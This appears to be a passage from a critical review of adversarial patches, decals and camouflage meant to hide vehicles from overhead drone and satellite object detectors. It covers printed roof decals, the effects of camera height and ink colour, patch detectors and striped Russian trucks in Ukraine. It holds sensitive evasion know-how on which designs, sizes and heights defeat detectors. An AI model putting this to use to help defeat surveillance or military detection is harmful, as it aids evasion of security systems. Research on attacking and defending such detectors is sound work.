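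Random strips have a surprisingly large effect, since strips on the ground barely cover the car. They may confuse the detector by adding strong edges next to the car or by causing false boxes, which lower mAP but do not count in the objectness measure.

The paper's conclusion about weather also depends on the choice of measure. Woo and Lee optimised some patches with simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light, and concluded that this did not help. The patches optimised without weather were stronger in all six comparisons when measured by objectness, but the weather-trained patches were stronger in all six when measured by mAP. On the roof, for example, the weather-trained patch lowered mAP to 4.10%. Weather training therefore seems to have had mixed effects, and nobody has yet tested it with printed patches in real rain or fog.

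The three strips reduced objectness most, by about 80%, with a moderate weight on the smoothness term. Without that term, the reduction was only 33.18%. A very high weight also limited it, to 47.19%, because the pattern became almost uniform. In Yuan and Zhang's rendered ground-level scenes, smoothness had helped only slightly. The difference may come from the scale of overhead images, which lose fine detail sooner.

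Woo and Lee's physical results come from an earlier paper by Du and colleagues. The table caption cites that paper, and all 11 values match. Du and colleagues recorded 1,084 frames with patches and 1,042 without in the car park, and 4,699 with and 526 without on the street. These add up to the 2,126 and 5,225 frames that Woo and Lee give as their own dataset. The text nevertheless describes the printing and filming as part of the new study.

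The 2026 paper therefore doesn't replicate the physical test, and it compares digital results from one set of patches with physical results from another. The earlier paper had already reported that roof patches work better physically. The 2026 abstract also gives the remaining objectness for roof patches as 0.197 to 0.343, but that range covers only the side street. Including the car park extends it to 0.746.

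Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch works better because it moves with the car, while strips on the ground can be misaligned or partly hidden. This is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that the strips are too narrow for the camera to record their pattern. Testing wider strips would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Printed patches that failed

Hartnett and colleagues got the opposite result. They attached printed patches about 1.2 metres wide to a Jeep in the Californian desert, placed others along its route and filmed it from a drone, mostly at about 120 metres. They ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the 22 videos and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

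The patches had worked in edited images. On a detector trained with drone pictures of one military vehicle, the larger patch lowered mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random patch of the same size had no effect. But average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so the detector still found the vehicle nearly as often. The mAP fell so far because the detector also reported many objects that were not there. Even if this patch had worked on the Jeep's roof, it would probably have drawn attention to the Jeep.

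Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale caused the failure. In the satellite images, a patch 160 pixels wide corresponded to a square of ground 48 metres wide, so the printed version was about 40 times too small. Even on a screen, shrinking the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely. They optimised one patch over random sizes from half to double, with no noticeable improvement, but that range is far short of a factor of 40.

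Printing alone was not the problem. When the researchers photographed the patches up close with a phone, the detector again reported objects inside them.

Du's group avoided several of these difficulties. They scaled the patch to its real size during optimisation, used pictures of the same street and car park where they later filmed, and filmed from about half the height or less. Their patches also aimed to lower objectness rather than disrupt the detector's output in general. The two studies are therefore compatible. A printed patch can affect an overhead detector when the attacker knows the model, the place and the approximate height of the camera, but it may do nothing if the scale is badly wrong.

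Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not a serious threat to overhead detectors at present. That is too broad a conclusion for their experiment, since they tried only one attack method and used expectation over transformation for only one patch. Some of their detectors were also poor. The one trained on satellite images had an mAP of 0.05 without any attack, compared with about 0.22 for the baseline model published with the dataset.

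Their stronger point is that a tarpaulin or a decoy may be cheaper than a patch and requires no knowledge of the detector. Neither their study nor the one by Du and colleagues tested these alternatives.

### Patches for many heights

An attacker has to account for both the patch's size relative to the vehicle and the number of pixels the patch covers in the image. The relative size stays the same at any height, and the attacker can measure it in advance, but the number of pixels depends on the camera, which the attacker doesn't control.

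The 2022 study of pictures taken from 25 to 120 metres rescales the patch during digital optimisation according to the height from which the drone took each picture. It also includes physical tests on objects of different sizes. *The Vanishing-Truth Patch* (2026) optimises a single patch over continuous changes of scale. It reports high success rates in hiding objects from three YOLO detectors on MAR20, a dataset of aircraft in overhead images, and better results than earlier methods. All three detectors are closely related CNNs, so these results are weak evidence that the patch would work on other designs.

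A patch of the right size can still fail if its colours and lighting look different in a photograph. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024) adjusts the pasted patch to the imaging conditions of its background, so that the optimisation uses a more realistic picture. The tests used computer-generated 3D scenes, which allow good control of light and weather but leave out the printer and the real camera. Tests of printed roof decals, such as those by Shrestha and colleagues (2026), include both.

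### Rust and imitation ground

Other designs are meant to go unnoticed by people as well as detectors. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rust-Style Patch*, used style transfer to make a patch that resembles rust. They search for the parts of the object to which the detector is most sensitive and limit the patch to those areas. A size threshold sets the balance between attack strength and natural appearance.

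*Rust-Style Patch* reports digital and physical tests on COCO's everyday photographs, and further tests on NWPU VHR-10, a set of aerial images. Its physical evidence therefore mainly concerns objects in ordinary photographs. A camera high above would blur the fine grain that makes rust recognizable, leaving reddish-brown areas that might still look natural on an old truck.

Background patches change the ground around the object instead. *CBA* (2023) uses them in an attack meant for the physical world, and a 2025 method by Woo and Lee balances a background patch's strength against its area. Area is a serious concern because surrounding a plane may take more printed material than covering it.

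*Background attack based on visual concealment for remote sensing* presents an attack designed to make the altered ground inconspicuous. One part of its loss keeps the local style close to that of the real background, and another keeps the pattern similar to the background as a whole. This could help hide the pattern from a person looking at the picture, but a pattern on the ground can lose much of its strength outside edited images, as the strips of Du and colleagues did.

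### Looking for the patch instead of the vehicle

Two years before NAPGuard, Van Etten trained a separate patch detector on ten existing patches, including some by Thys and colleagues and some by Adhikari's group, pasted onto satellite images. The score was F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The detector scored a nearly perfect 0.999 on 1,029 test images. But the test used the same ten patches as the training, so the result shows only that software can recognise patterns it was trained on.

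Van Etten then made 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in VisDrone images. Some were partly transparent, which might make them harder to notice. The 24 patches lowered the average F1 score for detecting vehicles from 0.55 to 0.38. A new patch detector, trained on ten of the 24, found the patches with an average F1 of 0.68, so they were usually easier to find than the unpatched vehicles.

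The average score was about 0.75 for the ten training patches and about 0.64 for the 14 unseen ones. Two black-and-white patches in the unseen group, which scored only 0.13 and 0.12, account for most of this gap. Without them, the unseen average was about 0.73, so the detector recognised most unseen patches almost as well as the ones it was trained on.

One of the two patches that the patch detector missed was also the strongest attack, lowering the score for vehicles to 0.25. Van Etten thinks the detector missed them because they looked so different from the coloured patches in its training set. Colour may not be the whole reason, since two patches in that set have "gray" in their names and the detector found both easily. The two it missed were not designed to blend in, so a bold pattern can evade a patch detector simply by being unfamiliar.

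Smaller and more transparent patches were harder to find, but they also hid vehicles less well. If the defender uses both detectors and takes the higher score, only four of the 24 patches make a vehicle less detectable than with no patch. Two of those four are the black-and-white ones, and the other two lower the score only from 0.55 to 0.49. Transparency is also harder to achieve on a truck than in software, because the attacker would have to print the patch in colours matched to the paint beneath it.

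No published study appears to have tested whether rust-like or background textures escape a patch detector in aerial images. Wise and Plested measured only colour distance, which is a poor substitute because a patch with ordinary colours can still have an unusual pattern. Ground-level results for natural-looking patches suggest that an existing patch detector would probably miss some of these textures at first and improve after training on examples. Rust-like patches could remain harder to detect because many trucks are rusty, so a detector that reported every rust-like area would raise many false alarms.

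Woo and Lee suggest another check, looking in video for detections that appear and disappear from frame to frame, since a patch may not work equally well in every frame. The check would not require any examples of patches, but they did not test it.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

The best-documented attempt to fool overhead detectors outside research uses stripes rather than an adversarial patch. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks*, published by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty in June 2026, reported that Russian military vehicles in occupied Ukraine had vivid stripes resembling the dazzle camouflage of the First World War. Experts said the stripes were meant to confuse the AI systems of Ukrainian drones.

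Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that the paint makes vehicles look different from the images used to train the drones' software. He thought the paint might work better than many people realise, but that any one pattern would work only for a short time. Ukraine could photograph the striped trucks and add the photos to the training data.

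This differs from the attacks above because there is no evidence that anyone optimised the stripes against a model. They are closer to Van Etten's black-and-white patches, which escaped a detector that had seen few similar patterns. Novak (2026), in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, an article in the Croatian newspaper *Jutarnji list*, says many people doubt the tactic because human operators still take part in the key decisions. An operator who sees the video could easily spot a striped truck.

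Neither report gives a success rate, so the stripes' effect is unknown. No reliable public source appears to document anyone using an optimised patch against overhead detectors outside research. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an army with a working patch would have good reason to keep it secret.

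## Whether realism weakens a patch or stops it transferring

Printable colours, natural-looking designs and small flat panels all restrict what an attacker can put on a patch. These restrictions seem bound to weaken the attack, though there is a reasonable argument that some of them also help a patch work on new models. A September 2026 study of printed roof decals tested both ideas more carefully than earlier work had.

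### The two arguments

The argument that realism weakens a patch starts from the fact that a constraint removes options. If $P$ is the set of all possible patches, $R$ the realistic ones among them, and $L$ the training loss that the attacker wants to minimise, then

$$\min_{p\in R}L(p)\;\ge\;\min_{p\in P}L(p)$$

The best realistic patch can't have a lower loss than the best patch overall, because the set of all patches includes every realistic one. This holds only for the best patches that exist, which an optimiser may not find, and only for the loss on the training model and images. An attacker usually cares about whether the patch works on another model when seen through a real camera.

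The argument that realism can help rests on this last gap. Part of what an optimiser puts into a patch suits only the model it was made on, or is too fine for a distant camera to record. Such detail lowers the training loss and does nothing elsewhere. The loss on a new target is

$$L_{\text{new}}(p)=L(p)+G(p)$$

where $G$ is the gap between the two losses. A constraint that removes mostly useless detail may raise $L$ a little and shrink $G$ by more. But a constraint could just as easily remove the features that models share, in which case both terms get worse. Which of these happens has to be measured.

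Attacks on whole images provide some evidence that constraints such as realism can improve transfer. *TESSER* (2025) blurs a faint perturbation at every step of the optimisation, on the grounds that fine detail tends to overfit the training model, and reports better transfer between model families. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate natural-looking images that classifiers get wrong. These images fooled the training classifier about as often as existing attacks did and transferred far better. The result is a poor test of how a constraint affects transfer, because the paper attributes the improvement partly to the method's freedom to generate any image, whereas perturbation attacks stay close to an existing one.

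### The roof-decal study

Shrestha and colleagues considered an attacker who sticks a printed decal on one flat upper surface of a vehicle, which a drone views from almost directly above. They rendered 12,562 aerial images of a simulated city with ten target vehicles. They optimised the decals on 855 views of seven vehicles and tested them on 2,534 views of the other three, a box truck and two pickups, from heights of 19 to 63 metres.

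The attacker had white-box access to two models: SegFormer-B0, a transformer that labels pixels, and RetinaNet, a CNN detector. The researchers tested transfer on nine other models. One of these, CLIPSeg, outlines whatever the user describes in words. The researchers tried three phrases with it, so the 11 models provided 13 test conditions.

The constraints came in five nested levels. At level 0 the optimiser could set every pixel freely. Level 1 removed detail that the camera could not record, and level 2 also discouraged colour changes except along the edges of an ordinary cargo marking. Level 3 allowed only a fixed set of inks. Level 4 also kept the colours close to those of the marking.

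For level 1, the number of patch pixels that fall within one image pixel is

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

where $R$ is the patch's width in pixels, $s$ its width in metres and $g$ the ground sample distance. With 256 pixels, 2 metres and 5.6 centimetres, $\rho$ is about 7.2. The camera would record such a decal as a square about 36 pixels wide, so the software blurred it before pasting it in.

### What the full set of constraints cost

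With a 1.2-metre decal, going from level 0 to level 4 cut the attack success rate on SegFormer-B0 from 4.2% to 0.1% of the vehicles the model had outlined in the clean pictures. Both runs used the same patch size, number of steps and training views, but the optimiser controlled 196,608 values at level 0 and 378 at level 4.

The fully constrained decal had essentially no effect, but the unconstrained one had little effect either. With a 2-metre decal and the camera nearly overhead, success was 55.5% without the constraints and 22.3% with them. This comparison is less controlled because the constrained run had twice as many optimisation steps and coarser blocks of colour. But the extra steps should have helped the constrained decal, so its lower success is still good evidence that realism weakens a patch.

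In a shorter trial of 400 steps, success peaked at level 2. The peak did not appear after 3,000 steps, which suggests that 400 steps were too few for the optimiser to search the larger set. The shorter trial alone could have led researchers to conclude that moderate realism strengthens a patch.

All of these comparisons tested the decals on a model used to make them. They support the claim that realism weakens a white-box attack, but they don't measure how realism affects transfer.

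### Printable colours and transfer

Shrestha and colleagues' comparison of inks does include transfer. They optimised 2-metre decals with two sets of colours, one spaced evenly through a screen's colour range and one taken from their chart of colours the printer could reproduce. On that chart, the median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4, on a scale where about 1 is barely visible. All other recorded settings were the same, and both decals met every constraint.

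They made three decals with each set, each from a different random starting point. The table shows average attack success rates. The control is the unoptimised cargo marking at the same size. The last column lists a winner only where all three decals made with one set clearly beat all three made with the other.

| Model | Control | Even colours | Printer's colours | Stronger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
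| DeepLabv3-R101 | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% | Printer's |
| SegFormer-B0 (white-box) | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% | Printer's |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | Printer's |
| FCN-R50 | 1.2% | 18.7% | 21.3% | Unclear |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | Unclear |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | Unclear |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% | Even |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 37.0% | 53.6% | 41.4% | Even |
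| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% | Even |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% | Even |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | Unclear |
| RetinaNet (white-box) | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% | Unclear |

The thirteenth condition is missing because CLIPSeg found no vehicles in the clean pictures when asked for "a vehicle seen from above".

The printer's colours did better on three of the six segmentation models with a fixed list of classes, but worse on CLIPSeg and on two of the four detectors. The three gains are weak evidence that realism aids transfer. One was on SegFormer-B0, which was used in training, and the gain on SegFormer-B2 was only half a percentage point. The third was 12 points on DeepLabv3, but it applies only to the 27% of vehicles that this model could already outline. CLIPSeg, which was also not used in training, showed a loss just as large.

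The gain on SegFormer-B0 also doesn't contradict the inequality above, because the inequality applies only to a set of colours and its subsets, and neither the printer's colours nor the evenly spaced ones are a subset of the other.

The repeated runs mattered because, after the first run alone, the printer's colours were ahead on all six segmentation models. Three runs per set are still few. If two methods were equally good, every run of one would beat every run of the other one time in ten by luck, so one of the 12 rows could easily be an accident. The repeats also used the same three test vehicles. When the researchers resampled these vehicles to estimate uncertainty, one resample in nine contained the same vehicle three times, so a 95% interval could exclude zero only if an effect held on each vehicle separately.

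### Why some colours work better

The obvious explanation was that printable colours are duller, so the optimiser relies less on detail that a distant camera would lose. Shrestha and colleagues made eleven more decals to test this on SegFormer-B0.

The first test kept eight inks and changed only how vivid they were. Patches in the printer's own colours succeeded 15.1% of the time. Patches with colours 1.5 times and twice as vivid, before the software clipped them to what a screen can show, succeeded 14.6% and 14.2% of the time. Only patches with colours half as vivid did clearly worse, at 10.3%, so duller colours were not an advantage.

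Next they varied the number of inks. Palettes of 3, 5, 8, 16 and 32 colours scored 11.0%, 11.9%, 15.1%, 10.7% and 12.6%. The scores showed no trend, so a smaller choice of colours was not the explanation either.

Finally, they kept the number of inks and their intended lightness and vividness the same, and chose the hues at random. Three such palettes scored 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. This spread is about three times the variation between runs with the same inks, so the choice of hues seems to matter. It is unknown why this printer's hues suited SegFormer-B0, and another printer's might not. The researchers optimised each palette only once, so small differences between palettes could be noise.

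Two other studies changed the colours of finished patches and got opposite results. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds camouflage from flat coloured cells. Each cell surrounds one of 256 points, and the optimiser moves the points while the palette stays fixed. Repainting a finished pattern in another camouflage palette made it about as weak as unoptimised cells.

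Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPGen*, replaced the colours of unrestricted patches with three random ones, which weakened the attack only slightly. On the detectors the patches were made for, mAP averaged 19.58% before the change and 22.92% or 26.08% after it, depending on the new palette, compared with 81.84% for a plain grey patch. They concluded that pattern matters more than colour, but two palettes are too few to support such a general claim, especially since both had a strong green as their brightest colour. The new colours may have preserved the patches' light and dark areas in one study and scrambled them in the other. The roof decals show that hue can matter even when the attacker optimises a new pattern for each palette.

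### What the controls change

The decals barely worked on detectors. In the main comparison, no detector's net attack success exceeded 2.6 percentage points, although one repeat on Faster R-CNN reached 2.9. The unoptimised marking accounted for between a third and nine tenths of the raw success rates. Poor transfer can't be the whole reason, because net success was only about 2 points even on RetinaNet, which was used to train the decals.

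The segmentation results depend on the choice of control. On SegFormer-B0, one of the decals in the printer's colours succeeded 12.7% of the time and the unoptimised cargo marking 0.1%, a difference of 12.6 points. A plain grey square of the same size succeeded 8.2% of the time, so using it as the control would reduce the difference to 4.5 points. An ordinary marking may help the model recognise a vehicle. On the box truck, the unoptimised decal improved the outline in 98% of views, and by more on average than the grey square did.

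Both controls are reasonable. The marking shows what changes when an attacker alters a normal decal, while the grey square shows how much of the attack could be achieved by covering part of the roof. Neither choice affects the comparison between the two sets of colours.

### One patch for every view

Most of the damage was under the decals. Across all the test views, the same decal removed from the model's outline 11.1% of the vehicle pixels it covered and 1.9% of those it didn't cover. To find out why the effect didn't spread, Shrestha and colleagues took 24 views of the two pickups from nearly overhead and optimised a separate 2-metre patch for each view.

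| Patch | Attack success rate | Vehicle pixels lost under the patch | Vehicle pixels lost beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable | 41.7% | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| Universal, free pixels | 58.3% | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| Fitted to one view, printable | 100% | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| Fitted to one view, free pixels | 100% | 48.4% | 47.0% |

Requiring a patch to work on every view weakened it more than making it realistic did. For a patch fitted to one view, the printability constraints reduced the damage beyond the patch from 47.0% to 26.2%. Requiring one free-pixel patch to work on every view reduced it to 6.5%.

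The patches fitted to one view are an upper bound on what an attacker could do, because the researchers optimised them without random changes of view or simulated printing and tested each on the picture it was made for. Failure on new vehicles does not mainly explain why the universal patches were weak, since a free-pixel patch from a shorter run removed only 3.3% of the pixels outside the patch even on its own training views.

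These results are a reason for caution about pictures in which a patch erases a whole vehicle from a model's output, because the pattern may be fitted to that one scene. A printed decal may be weak because it has to work everywhere.

### Weak optimisers that look like strong defences

A low success rate can also mean that the optimiser failed. When Shrestha and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access to the segmentation model UPerNet-Swin-T, the decal succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the control. The same attack on a similar model with a CNN in place of the Swin transformer succeeded 12.5% of the time. This difference doesn't establish that Swin's local attention made it immune.

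But the loss on Swin had risen during the optimisation. The attack was designed to lower the probability $p$ that a pixel belongs to a vehicle. Like an attention weight, this probability has a gradient of $p(1-p)$, which is tiny when the model is confident. On a typical vehicle pixel outside the decal, the gradient was about 0.01 for SegFormer-B0 and 0.0003 for the Swin model, so the optimiser got almost no signal about those pixels.

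The researchers then lowered the score directly and changed how the optimiser chose inks. The loss on Swin now fell, and the decal succeeded 5.9% of the time, a net of 5.6 points. The net on the CNN version rose from 11.5 to 15.2 points. Swin may still be the harder target, but the size of the difference is uncertain because there was only one run per model.

This raises a doubt about the drop from 4.2% to 0.1% under full constraints, since those runs used the original optimiser. The doubt is probably minor, because in a shorter test with a 2-metre decal on SegFormer-B0, the new method did no better than the old one on unseen vehicles (13.9% compared with 14.7%). However, the paper does not report repeating the 1.2-metre pair.

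Other studies show signs of the same problem. When Li and colleagues optimised *CAPGen* patches from the start with three fixed colours, mAP averaged 48.04%, compared with 22.92% when they recoloured a finished patch with the same three colours. The first optimisation could apparently have found the recoloured patch, so its weak result was due to the search rather than the limit on colours.

In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, a constraint even strengthened the attack on the detector used in training. The method groups similar neighbouring pixels into flat areas of colour and adjusts the groups throughout the optimisation. Two such patches lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 22.23% and 16.28%, while an ordinary patch lowered it to 24.97%. The ordinary patch could have contained the same flat areas, but its optimisation didn't produce them.

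The comparison is somewhat biased because the grouped patches came from a search over as many as 216 combinations of settings. Removing the printability term from the ordinary patch should only have given the optimiser more freedom, but it raised average precision to 44.60%. This may be partly luck, since there was only one patch of each kind.

### Height and the printed decal

The camera also has to be able to resolve a patch's detail. In simulation, with the camera nearly overhead, the decal in the printer's colours became much less effective against SegFormer-B0 as the camera moved higher.

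| Height | Vehicles counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 68 | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 55 | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 60 | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 55 | 3.6% |

With the study's virtual camera, a 2-metre decal is about 57 pixels wide from 25 metres up and 26 pixels wide from 55 metres. Tilting the camera also weakened the attack, with success falling from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees, though the researchers had optimised the decals only for views from almost directly above. Lighting mattered less, with success rates ranging from 10.8% to 17.4% at different times of day.

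For the physical test, they printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair with and without the decal. A model photographed from proportionally closer looks as large as a real vehicle, so each camera distance corresponds to a height above a real vehicle. This height was within the simulated range for 21 pairs, and the detector found the vehicle in both photographs of every one of those pairs.

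Zero successes do not mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of 21 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{21}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/21}=0.133$$

The paper gives the simulated rate as 12.1%, below this bound. If the decal worked that often on real pictures, 21 straight failures would still happen about 7% of the time. The test therefore didn't detect a physical effect, but it can't show that the attack was weaker after printing.

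Even this bound is too tight if the photographs aren't independent, and they may not be, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one trial would raise the bound to 34.8%. It's also hard to tell where the 12.1% comes from, since the study reports 28.9% for SegFormer-B0 within 10 degrees of vertical and at most 11% for any detector at any angle. The physical test used RetinaNet, which the decal fooled in only 5.1% of simulated views. At that rate, the decal would fail in all 21 pairs a third of the time.

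The researchers could not test segmentation physically because SegFormer outlined the vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs. The decals had worked best against segmentation in simulation, so the physical test covered the less promising half of the attack.

One pair of photographs, taken from closer than the simulated range, did show a success, with the detector's confidence falling from 0.570 to 0.356. This fits the effect of height, but only two such close pairs were usable.

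The test is also weak evidence about real vehicles outdoors, because a die-cast car has different materials and reflections, and the decal lay in a pickup's cargo bed, not on a roof. Shrestha and colleagues note that their result agrees with the failed desert test by Hartnett's group and with Woo and Lee. The agreement with Woo and Lee adds little, because their physical figures came from Du and colleagues, whose printed roof patches had a clear effect on one street. About 100 independent pairs without a success would lower the upper bound on the success rate to 3%, enough to detect a real gap between simulation and print.

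### Constrained patches on unseen detectors

Other tests on person detectors give mixed results on transfer. *CAPGen* includes a comparison that its authors don't discuss. They made unrestricted patches with the method of Thys and colleagues and natural-looking ones with the 2021 GAN method. They made both kinds on each of six detectors and tested each patch on the other five. The table gives each patch's mAP on the detector it was made on and the average over the other five.

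| Detector the patch was made on | Natural, on that detector | Natural, on the other five | Unrestricted, on that detector | Unrestricted, on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 23.8% | 39.9% | 10.3% | 57.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 57.1% | 40.5% | 33.7% | 47.3% |
| YOLOv4 | 69.5% | 47.0% | 15.5% | 43.3% |
| YOLOv5s | 36.9% | 58.1% | 31.6% | 53.9% |
| YOLOv5m | 64.9% | 57.3% | 19.8% | 31.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 17.4% | 54.1% | 6.5% | 69.2% |

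(For the natural YOLOv4 patch, one published value conflicts with the published average, and the table relies on the average.)

The natural patches were weaker every time on the detectors they were made for, with an average mAP of 45%, compared with 20% for the other patches. On unseen detectors, both kinds averaged about 50%, and the natural patch was stronger in three of six cases.

That is the best evidence here that a constraint can remove mostly the part of a patch's effect that would not have transferred. It isn't conclusive, because the two methods differ in more than naturalness. Another natural patch, the dynamic one by Guesmi's group, averaged 42% on its own detectors and 56% on the others, so it was still weaker than the unrestricted patch. Unrestricted patches also remained stronger across nine detectors in the comparison by Lin and colleagues, though some of those figures were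 doubtful.

*UV-Attack* (2025) searches a diffusion model for clothing textures that hide the wearer from detectors. The researchers compared two versions of the attack, changing only whether it used guidance, which makes the textures more realistic by pushing them towards typical pictures for the prompt. Guidance reduced both the attack's white-box strength, on the detector used for training, and its transfer to unseen detectors. The researchers suggest that guidance removes useful patterns by confining the search to the most probable images.

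Constraints on structure worked better than this constraint on appearance. Of the two flat-colour patches, the one that was weaker on YOLOv2 beat the ordinary patch on six of seven unseen detectors. Average precision across the seven was 55.9%, compared with 60.2% for the ordinary patch. The other flat-colour patch was the strongest on YOLOv2 but averaged 59.0% on the unseen detectors, so being stronger on the training model did not make it transfer better.

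The Voronoi camouflage also transferred when software applied it to the clothes of rendered people. The researchers made the patterns using YOLOv10b and tested them on YOLO versions 9 to 12. Average precision was about 0.37 lower on average than with unoptimised cells in the same colours, and the drop ranged from 0.18 on the most resistant model to 0.51 on the least. But they did not test an unrestricted pattern on the clothes, so it is unknown how much the camouflage style weakened the attack. The detectors were also all related. Optimising on several different models is a more direct way to find shared weaknesses, and it had modestly improved transfer between fused visible-thermal detectors.

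Very few studies have tested transfer with physical patches. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) optimised natural patches in a real scene instead of in software. A patch made this way for Faster R-CNN lowered confidence by 52.4% on average across several detectors, compared with 39.1% for a digital version tested digitally. Including the real camera in the optimisation may have helped, but the two patches were also tested differently, and results varied between detectors. The researchers who developed the grouped patches also tested them physically on unseen models, and wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported".
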